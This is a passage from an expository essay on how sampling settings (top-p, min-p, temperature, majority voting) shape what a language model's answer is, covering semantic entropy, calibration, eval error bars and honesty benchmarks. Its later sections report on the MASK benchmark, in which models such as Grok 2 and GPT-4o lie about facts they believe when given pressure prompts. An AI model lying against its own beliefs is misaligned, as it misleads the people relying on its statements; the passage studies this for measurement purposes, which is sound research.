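If tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at each step, the decoder could choose A or B at the first step but only A at the next two. After a full stop, p returns to 0.9.

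The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, using the model with 1.3 billion parameters and true prompts:

| Method (p=0.9) | Named-entity error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-p | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Shrinking p, λ=0.9 | 41.1% | 30.7% |
| With a reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% |
| With a reset and a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| With a reset and a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |
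| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 33.1% |

With the floor at 0.3, factual-nucleus sampling removed about four fifths of the extra errors that top-p made compared with greedy decoding, and it produced much less repetition than greedy decoding. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) still used it as a baseline, with the floor at 0.7. Under this method, whether a model can produce a word depends partly on the word's position, so a name with a probability of 0.2 may be possible as the first word of a sentence but not as the last.

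### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their main benchmark results are the percentages of questions Mistral 7B answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
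|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |

Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so min-p's 26.3% at T=2 suggests that the model still produced readable answers, not that it could answer the science questions correctly. On GSM8K, min-p scored far higher than the other method at T=1.5, but only about half as high as either method at T=0.7.

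*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) rechecked the evidence for min-p. The original paper had left out a third of its human ratings, those for sampling without a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues included these ratings and, using only the half of the study with looser cut-offs, ran 12 tests of whether people rated min-p above a rival method. Min-p was rated significantly higher in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

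They also reran GSM8K on models from four families, with 31 temperatures and six values each for top-k, top-p and min-p. When each method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was no better than the others. With a second prompt format, it scored higher on two of 12 models. For creative writing judged by a language model, the original paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p, although the gaps were small.

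Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also ran a new human study, in which they changed the task and scoring guide and applied temperature before the cut-off instead of after it. They still maintain that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in the new study, min-p scored higher than the alternatives only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in other conditions.

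The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues let each method use its best temperature. Min-p may well help someone who needs T=1.5 for variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures. But a user who only wants correct answers can lower the temperature instead.

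### Measurements on current models

Few studies have measured how cut-offs affect factual recall in current models. Most of the recent tests use mathematics, reasoning or long documents, and many of the large differences appear only at temperatures higher than products normally use.

La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without a cut-off, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The loss came from replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not from more wrong answers. Cut-offs recovered most of the loss, so at these temperatures they mainly helped the models finish a reply.

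In La Rosa's tests, no cut-off clearly improved accuracy over plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 for the six models whose accuracy had not fallen by T=1. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, La Rosa could not rule out a true gain of up to 9 points. However, min-p raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by about 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that had lost accuracy by T=1.

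Roush and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the original min-p paper, tested 29 open-weight models and also found little difference between cut-off rules at T=1. In one test, which comes closer to factual questions, they hid 16 facts in novels of up to a million tokens and asked the models to retrieve them. At T=1, all the rules did about equally well. At T=1.5 and a million tokens, models retrieved 73% of the facts with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% without a cut-off. Stricter cut-offs led at T=1 only on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, where the best of them scored 39.5% and top-p scored 36.6%.

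Three other papers add less evidence than they seem to. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that accuracy with top-p nearly collapsed at T=2 on the maths benchmark GSM8K. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, but it takes its top-p and min-p figures from *Top-H Decoding*, so it is not a second measurement. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) did use factual questions, from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but to test an add-on to nine sampling rules. The add-on's gains in accuracy were statistically significant for only one of the nine.

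No published study appears to test how different top-p values affect factual recall in the current flagship models, and outsiders can no longer set top-p on several of them.

### When a setting makes an answer impossible

Suppose a model gives the true answer A a probability of 0.90 and the false answer B 0.10. Without a cut-off, one reply in ten would be B on average. With top-p at 0.9, A reaches the threshold alone, so B can never appear, and an evaluator could draw a million replies and conclude that the model never produces B.

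Normally, 1,000 replies without B would be good evidence that B's probability is below about 0.3%. Under a cut-off, they are evidence only about a system with the same settings and prompt. If rewording the question lowers A's probability to 0.89, A no longer reaches the threshold, and B goes from never appearing to appearing 11% of the time. Rounding could have the same effect if A is close enough to the threshold.

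Min-p can remove an even larger share when an answer has many wordings. Suppose "Wallace" has a probability of 0.50, and twelve replies naming Darwin each begin with a different token, each with a probability of 0.04. With a base of 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so min-p removes all twelve tokens. The model then never names Darwin, although it would in 48% of replies without the cut-off. Top-p at 0.9 would keep ten of the twelve.

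An evaluator may not know that a cut-off is active. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp's server defaults to 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p. Someone who sets only the temperature could therefore be using three cut-offs. La Rosa had to name the intended sampling rule in each request to keep the others off. Even a test at temperature zero uses a cut-off, since greedy decoding is equivalent to top-k with k=1.

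A company whose chatbot uses top-p at 0.9 could truthfully say that the chatbot never gives B in reply to this prompt, even though the underlying model gives B a probability of 0.10. Milder cut-offs leave less room for confusing the chatbot's behavior with the model's probabilities. At 0.99, the lower of the typical thresholds that Anthropic gave for Claude, the tokens excluded at each step have a total probability of at most 1%. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can turn off every cut-off or read B's probability directly.

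## Drawing one answer from many samples

An outsider can estimate the most frequent meaning among a model's answers by sampling, even when the provider hides the token probabilities and temperature setting. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and every sampling setting.
2. Send the prompt many times, each time in a new session.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply.
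4. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
5. Count the groups, treating refusals and unreadable replies as groups of their own.
6. Report the leading answer with its share, the number of samples and a margin of error.

The right settings are the product's own if the claim is about what the product tells people, and T=1 with no cut-off if it is about the model's own probabilities. Repeating the prompt at temperature zero is no substitute because the counts would reflect rounding, as they did in the Feynman experiment.

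In the earlier example about *The Origin of Species*, 100 replies might consist of 37 "Wallace", 27 "Charles Darwin", 19 "Darwin" and 17 "It was Darwin". An evaluator who skipped step 4 would report Wallace. After the equivalent replies are grouped, Darwin leads by 63 to 37, and the evaluator would report "Darwin, in 63% of 100 replies, 95% interval 53% to 72%".

### How many samples a vote needs

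Suppose one answer has a true share of 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4. A majority of five samples picks the first answer if it appears three, four or five times, which has a probability of

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

So a vote of five samples returns the more frequent answer about 68% of the time and the less frequent one about one time in three. *PETS* (2026), a paper on allocating samples efficiently, calls the 68% the self-consistency rate, meaning the chance that a finite vote agrees with an infinitely large one. It rises to about 85% with 25 samples and 98% with 101.

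The number of samples needed to find the most probable answer depends mostly on the gap between the top two. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number grows with one over the square of that gap. If the two answers have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, about 65 samples give a 95% chance of identifying the more probable one. If the shares are 0.51 and 0.49, it takes about 6,800 samples, and an evaluator would do better to report a near-tie.

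Estimating the share itself is a separate task. For a 95% chance of being within a distance d of the true share p, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.1, this gives about 92 samples. Halving d to 0.05 takes about 369.

These figures assume that the evaluator chose the number of samples in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until one answer leads by three votes will eventually get a winner, even if the two answers are equally likely, in which case it takes nine replies on average. *CITE* (2026) offers a method for checking the count during sampling. The evaluator names an answer beforehand, and the method limits the chance of wrongly certifying it as the single most frequent one, no matter when the evaluator stops.

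### Voting after different reasoning

The best-known use of such a vote is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. This method samples many replies from the model, each with written-out reasoning, and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Each answer's share of the replies estimates its total probability over all the reasoning that leads to it.

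In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled reply it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both sampled replies gave the right answer, 25.

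Wang and colleagues drew 40 replies per question and compared the vote with a single greedy reply that also included reasoning. These are their results on the GSM8K maths problems:

| Model | Greedy | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

PaLM's greedy and majority answers must have differed on at least 17.9% of the questions, since accuracy rose by that many points. The gains on factual questions were smaller. PaLM's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, where answers combine several facts. The vote added only 1.1 points on an easy science test where PaLM's greedy answers were already 95.3% correct. These results come from old models.

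Giving more probable replies more weight did not improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's replies by its full probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% when they simply counted the replies for each answer. A reply's probability shrinks with its length, so a few short replies probably dominated the total. After they corrected for length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was 74.1%.

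*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes later methods that adjust the count in other ways. One weights each reply by the model's reported confidence, and another draws more samples for questions it predicts will be difficult. The survey also cites a finding that, in some settings, the length of the reasoning is a better guide than the frequency of the answer.

### When more votes lower accuracy

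Voting over more samples identifies the model's most frequent answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. On the hypothetical chemistry test from the discussion of temperature, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, and one wrong answer takes the remaining probability on each question.

| Samples per question | Easy half | Near-ties | Whole test |
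|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 69.9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 31% | 65.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% | 57.8% |

Accuracy rises at first because the vote corrects occasional mistakes on the easy questions. After that, more samples help little on those questions, and the vote picks the wrong answer in more of the near-ties. The survey cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased.

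*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general result that the vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of samples if the right answer is the most frequent one. If a wrong answer is the most frequent, adding samples makes the vote return that answer more consistently. According to the paper, a test made up mostly of questions where the right answer is the most frequent can make larger votes look better on all questions, hiding the ones where they reinforce a wrong answer. A history test that includes a few questions about popular misconceptions would have this problem.

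### Semantic entropy

A program can match the final answers to maths problems because they are numbers, but sentences are harder to group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two replies in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?" The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to check for entailment.

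They then measured how far the groups disagree. If P(c | x) is the total probability of the replies in group c for prompt x, the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

This is zero when every reply means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more groups. In the example with Darwin at 0.65 and Wallace at 0.35, it is 0.65. Treating the four wordings as separate answers would give 1.36, even if all four named Darwin. When the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a discrete version of the formula uses each group's share of the samples instead.

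Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect a kind of hallucination (false or unsupported output) that they call confabulation. Confabulations are wrong and also arbitrary, so another random seed could produce a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

They tested six open-weight models on 400 questions from each of five question sets. For each question they drew ten replies at T=1 to calculate the entropy, and one at T=0.1, which they treated as the model's "best generation" and marked right or wrong. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with guessing scoring 0.5.

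| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The samples thus gave useful warnings about errors in a nearly greedy answer.

Grouping by entailment sometimes separates answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model replied "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Before counting answers, an evaluator has to decide how much precision the question requires.

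### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten replies give the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later studies suggest that such cases are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples for a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time.

Popular misconceptions are an obvious source of wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and it scored only 0.58 at telling them apart. The test sampled five replies per question at T=0.7, and a lower temperature hides disagreement. *HACK* (2025) found high-certainty hallucinations at both T=0.5 and T=1, with more at T=0.5.

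The problem persists in newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of questions. All the samples fell into one group for between 39% (ambiguous trivia questions) and 99% (summaries of financial texts) of hallucinated answers. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 depending on the dataset, little better than guessing.

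Their grouping method may have contributed to the 99%. Pawar and colleagues grouped replies whose numerical representations were similar enough, rather than testing entailment, so two summaries that differed in a single figure could easily end up in the same group. On the same financial summaries, a measure that used the degree of similarity without forming groups scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. This suggests that the replies differed in ways the grouping didn't capture.

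Pawar and colleagues also tried adding token probabilities. With GPT-5.4, a score that combines the uncertainty about each token with the variation in confidence between replies did better than semantic entropy on all seven datasets, but it still missed many errors. When all the samples agreed, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored as less uncertain than the typical non-hallucinated answer.

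Token probabilities can also seem to contradict the samples. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a small Qwen model chose D with practically no uncertainty about the token, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 0.999 during sampling, the chance of getting another letter in three of five draws would be about 1 in 100 million. The two measurements probably come from different settings or prompts, so the example is weak evidence that models are uncertain about answers while certain about tokens.

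Samples can also agree because the model keeps declining to answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to reply "I don't know" does so with low entropy, as it does when it states a well-learned fact, so refusals need their own group in step 5.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for questions that a model gets wrong under every rewording and every plausible setting, which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. It uses "semantic illusion" for a question that the model gets wrong as first worded but right in at least one rewording. Resampling one prompt may never reveal a semantic illusion, so an evaluator should also try a few paraphrases and report the counts for each.

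### Whether shares express degrees of belief

If a model answers "Darwin" in 63% of samples, its confidence in that answer may be 63%. One way to test this is to check whether the sample shares are calibrated.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The researchers asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at T=1 and grouped the answers by matching their text. They then compared the most frequent answer's share of the 100 samples with its accuracy. For all four models, answers with larger shares were more often right. For o1-preview, the share was roughly equal to the accuracy.

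The test matched answers by text instead of meaning, so it counted different wordings of the same answer separately and made some shares too low. The question writers also kept a question only if at least one of four replies, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong, which made GPT-4o look less accurate for a given share than it would on ordinary questions.

Even a perfect match would show only that shares help predict accuracy. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper first posted in 2025, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that token probabilities mix beliefs about the world with habits of wording and the aim of giving the best answer. For instance, models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

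The paper's main example is a coin biased towards heads. Say it lands heads 70% of the time. A model that copies faithful reports of past tosses should produce "heads" in 70% of samples. A model asked to predict the next toss should produce "heads" every time, because always guessing heads gives the highest accuracy. Both models could represent the same 70% chance, so we can't infer the chance a model represents from its share of "heads" samples alone. The paper attributes much of the overconfidence researchers find in chatbots to this difference.

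Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate but cite evidence that they do better than token probabilities. Wei and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models they tested overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. The o1-preview result also fits the theory poorly, because a model trained to give its best guess should have produced shares well above its accuracy. The match could be a coincidence under the theory, which doesn't predict it.

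Further evidence suggests that sampling may not reveal a spread of beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) found that under some conditions, models make nearly deterministic choices even at a nonzero temperature, for example by always giving the single best-fitting estimate. If a coin landed heads seven times in ten tosses, such a model might estimate its chance of heads as 0.7 in every sample, even though 0.6 and 0.8 are also quite plausible after so few tosses. The paper warns that researchers who treat these outputs as random draws can infer a "false prior", a set of initial beliefs that the model doesn't have.

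An answer's share of the samples shows how often the model gives that answer at particular settings. Where someone has checked shares against accuracy on similar questions, as with o1-preview on SimpleQA, an evaluator can also use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Sampling makes test scores noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

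Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger pool. If x is a question's expected score and σ² is the variance between replies to that question, a test with n questions and K replies to each has an average score with variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

More replies shrink the second term but not the first. In Miller's example, the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and the probability of a correct answer at T=1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance, before dividing by n, is then:

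| Method | Between questions | Between replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=1, one reply | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| T=1, two replies | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| T=1, four replies | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| T=0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

At T=0, every probability becomes 1 or 0. The replies to each question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, so the total variance is the same as for one sampled reply. The score would look more stable when the evaluator reran the same questions, but it would be no more precise as an estimate of the model's ability.

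Lowering the temperature can also change the score being estimated. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, the expected score is 67% at T=1 and 75% at T=0. Miller recommends sampling several replies per question, or reading the probability of the right answer directly when the model answers in one token without reasoning.

### Thirty replies in a court opinion

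Judge Newsom's 2024 concurrence in *United States v. Deleon* is an unusual example of someone with authority interpreting repeated samples. The trial court had increased a robber's sentence because he "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the sentence. Newsom agreed that precedent required this result but thought earlier courts had misread the phrase. Dictionaries define the two words separately, so he asked chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means.

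ChatGPT and Claude gave similar definitions. He then asked Claude again and got a slightly different answer, which worried him because a printed dictionary doesn't change between readings. (He asked in the same chat, so the first exchange may have influenced the second answer.) He therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 replies varied in length, structure and examples, but he found a "common core": physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

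Newsom came to see the variation as a virtue. He argues that if someone asked people on the street what the phrase means, no two would use the same words, and the ordinary meaning would be whatever their answers had in common. This is a sensible way to read 30 definitions. But ten replies from one model show how stable that model's output is, rather than how ten different people would answer, and they could all share a bias in its training text.

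He also found the common core by reading the replies, without a rule for grouping them. One of Claude's replies includes stopping someone by blocking their path, which needs no contact and arguably no device. As he notes, he asked for a definition, not whether the cashier in this case was physically restrained. Answers to a yes-or-no question about the cashier would have been easier to count.

In a footnote, Newsom says that a law clerk put the question to an OpenAI model with the temperature at zero, to get closer to the model's "best guess". Newsom considered the reply much like ChatGPT's. But the reply ends by distinguishing physical measures from "verbal commands or psychological tactics", which favours a defendant who pointed a gun without touching anyone. None of the ten ChatGPT replies in the appendix makes this distinction. The clerk used a different interface, so the temperature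 may not explain the difference. Still, a lawyer who quoted only the temperature-zero reply would have had an argument that the ten samples don't support.

### Whether a vote can speak for the model

A critic could say that an evaluator who counts the replies from separate runs and takes the majority is inventing an answer. A committee's majority can speak for all its members because they agreed to this beforehand, but no such agreement covers a model's runs.

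If a model names Darwin in 63 of 100 replies, it is fair to object to the claim "the model says Darwin" because nothing in the network marks the most common answer as official. The same objection applies to greedy decoding, since the greedy output is not marked as official either, and whoever sets the temperature makes that choice. The objection does not apply to the statement "at T=1, this model names Darwin in about 63% of replies", which only describes how often an answer appears.

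The objection is harder to answer when an evaluator votes on parts of an answer. For example, three replies might give a person's birth date as August 26, 1910; August 27, 1911; and September 26, 1911. August wins the vote on the month, 26 wins on the day, and 1911 wins on the year. The result is August 26, 1911, which appears in none of the replies. Counting whole answers avoids this, and here would produce a three-way tie.

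Some systems generate several candidate answers and choose one before the user sees anything. The survey of test-time methods describes best-of-N, which ranks the candidates and returns the top one, and methods that return the answer most candidates agree on. If a provider builds such a step into a product, the chosen answer is the reply the user receives, and the critic's complaint about invented answers no longer applies to it.

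An internal vote also changes what an outsider measures. If each line of reasoning gives an answer with probability 0.6 and the product returns the majority answer from 25 of them, an evaluator who samples the product will see that answer about 85% of the time. That figure is correct for the product but overstates how often a single run of the model gives the answer.

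## Judging honesty when the outputs differ

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely repeats a myth is honest but not truthful, and someone who tries to lie but is misinformed may say something true. To apply either word to a language model, an evaluator must first choose which of the model's possible replies counts as its statement. To judge honesty, the evaluator also needs a belief to compare the statement with. Evaluators usually look for one by asking the model more questions, but its answers to those can differ too.

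### One product and 150,000 false denials

Suppose a customer asks a drug company's chatbot whether a cough syrup contains alcohol, which it does. At the product's settings, 85% of the chatbot's replies are yes and 15% are no, and its greedy output is yes. When an evaluator asks the same model in new sessions without the company's instructions, nearly every reply is yes, which suggests that the model believes the syrup contains alcohol.

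| What counts as the answer | The answer | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most probable string | Depends on the wordings | Unclear | Unclear |
| Most frequent meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivered reply | Yes for 85% of customers, no for 15% | Varies by customer | Varies by customer |
| Whole distribution | 85% yes, 15% no | In 85% of replies | In 85% of replies |
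| Deployed system's output | Yes or no, at rates that the settings affect | In 85% of replies at present | In 85% of replies at present |

The most probable string could be a denial if the correct 85% is split among many wordings. The chatbot gets a perfect verdict under two of the other definitions, yet if a million customers ask the question, about 150,000 will read that the syrup contains no alcohol. The correct answers most people get don't help a customer who must avoid alcohol and is told the syrup has none.

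The company could reduce the number of false denials without retraining the model. If the answer is a single token, sampling at T=0.5 instead of T=1 would reduce them to about 30,000 in a million, and T=0.25 to about 1,000 in a million. A hidden majority vote over 25 independent replies would reduce them to about 17 in a million. The product would become much more truthful, although nothing in the network that could count as a belief had changed.

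### TruthfulQA used three kinds of answer

The best-known truthfulness test, *TruthfulQA* (2021), used more than one definition of a model's answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its 817 questions to invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. For the main results, they generated each answer with greedy decoding and judged it themselves. In a multiple-choice version, they added up the probabilities of the listed true answers and divided by the total for all the listed answers. They selected 437 of the questions by sampling GPT-3 several times at nonzero temperatures and removing any question it consistently got right.

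The cough syrup question would get a different result at each stage. The greedy answer would get full marks. If "yes" and "no" were the only listed options and their probabilities were unchanged, the multiple-choice score would be 0.85. In the selection stage, ten samples would have an 80% chance of including a denial, so the test would probably keep the question as one that the model gets wrong.

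Greedy decoding also didn't give GPT-3 a fixed level of truthfulness. With the same weights, 20.4% of its greedy answers were true under the default prompt, 58.1% under a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and 12.5% under one that encouraged false answers.

None of these figures measures honesty. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I don't know" passes even if the model has the information. They note that it would be hard to establish whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give.

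### How MASK looks for a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It defines lying as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, intending the receiver to believe S. If B is false, the model is inaccurate but can still be honest.

Each of the 1,500 test examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a "pressure prompt", a realistic request that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. Ren and colleagues then ask the same neutral question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. Another language model converts each reply into a definite answer or marks it as evasive. If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers record "no belief", and the example cannot count as a lie.

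The main score uses one reply to each pressure prompt. A stricter score, called Lying@10, uses ten replies and counts a lie if any of them contradicts the model's belief. The table gives some of the results, for models from early 2025 or before.

| Model | Lied in one run | Lied at least once in ten | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
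| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.9% | 57.7% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

Grok 2 was far more accurate than Llama 3.2 1B but lied far more often, so a test of accuracy would have been a poor guide to their honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-1.5B lied equally often in one run, but over ten runs Qwen lied on many more of the examples. The lies were also spread unevenly across examples. If GPT-4o had a 44.5% chance of lying on every example, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on more than 99% of them, but it did so on only 63%. Assuming its average rate was the same in both tests, it lied in roughly 70% of runs, on average, on the examples where it lied. Much of its lying was therefore more persistent than the chatbot's 15%.

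A commenter on the LessWrong page for *The MASK Benchmark* correctly objected that the ten-run score doesn't distinguish infrequent from frequent lying. A model that lies in 15% of replies to a prompt has an 80% chance of lying at least once in ten replies, and one that lies in 50% has a 99.9% chance. The ten-run score is useful for finding prompts that can produce a lie, but the average share of replies that are lies is a better measure of how many people would read one.

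### When instability looks like lying

MASK's rules can also count random variation as lying. Ren and colleagues design the scenarios to create an intent to mislead, but they don't check each reply for it. Suppose a model says yes in 85% of replies and no in 15%, whether or not it is under pressure. Its three neutral answers will all be "yes" in 61% of tests (0.85³) and all be "no" in 0.3%. In the other 38%, the verdict is "no belief".

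Even when the three answers agree, a reply under pressure may contradict them by chance. A model unaffected by the pressure would then appear to lie in about 9% of one-run tests and 50% of ten-run tests, though the two indirect questions would reduce both figures. The scores for the smallest models may therefore partly reflect instability. This explanation fits larger models less well because they passed the consistency checks more often.

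At temperature zero, the three neutral answers would be the same apart from rounding effects, so repeating the question would test almost nothing. Fewer examples would end in "no belief", and the evaluator could find a lie in more examples as a result. Temperature can therefore affect an honesty score by changing the model's answers to the belief questions as well as its statement.

Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a ready-made version of the test, uses one reply given under pressure and three belief questions by default. Users can change both numbers and the temperature, so two published MASK scores for the same model may come from different procedures.

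### What a greedy answer leaves out

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as someone's private data. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn argue that tests based on greedy decoding can make unlearning look successful when it isn't, because the information can still appear in sampled replies. For example, a greedy test could miss an address that the model reveals in 2% of samples, and a developer might wrongly announce that the model had forgotten it. The researchers propose measures that use many samples to estimate how much the model's whole output distribution reveals.

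Even a thousand samples may miss what a network contains. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who made a certain vehicle. They collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T=1 for each question. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the network's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. In their terms, a model knows a fact to the degree that a scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones:

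$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

By this measure, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on the models' output probabilities. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all the questions.

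One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Gemma never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, but the classifier scored that answer highest.

It would be strange to call "BMW" a lie when the model practically never produces "Volvo Buses", the classifier's top choice. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue isn't lying when they say the wrong one. But an evaluator might call "BMW" a lie if the classifier's top choice counts as the model's belief, because the answer then contradicts that belief.

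The classifier's ranking is also weaker evidence of a belief than the word "knowledge" suggests. The researchers supplied the answer, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Some correct rankings could be luck, since a random score would put the right answer ahead of 20 wrong ones about 5% of the time. And information that a classifier can extract may play no part in how the network produces its replies.

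Choosing answers differently made only a modest difference to accuracy:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Classifier's choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Classifier's choice with the right answer added | 32.0% |

At least one sample was right on 44.3% of the questions, about twice the share that greedy decoding got right. But a correct answer among 1,000 samples is poor evidence of knowledge, because the model may have guessed it.

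### Whether there is a belief to contradict

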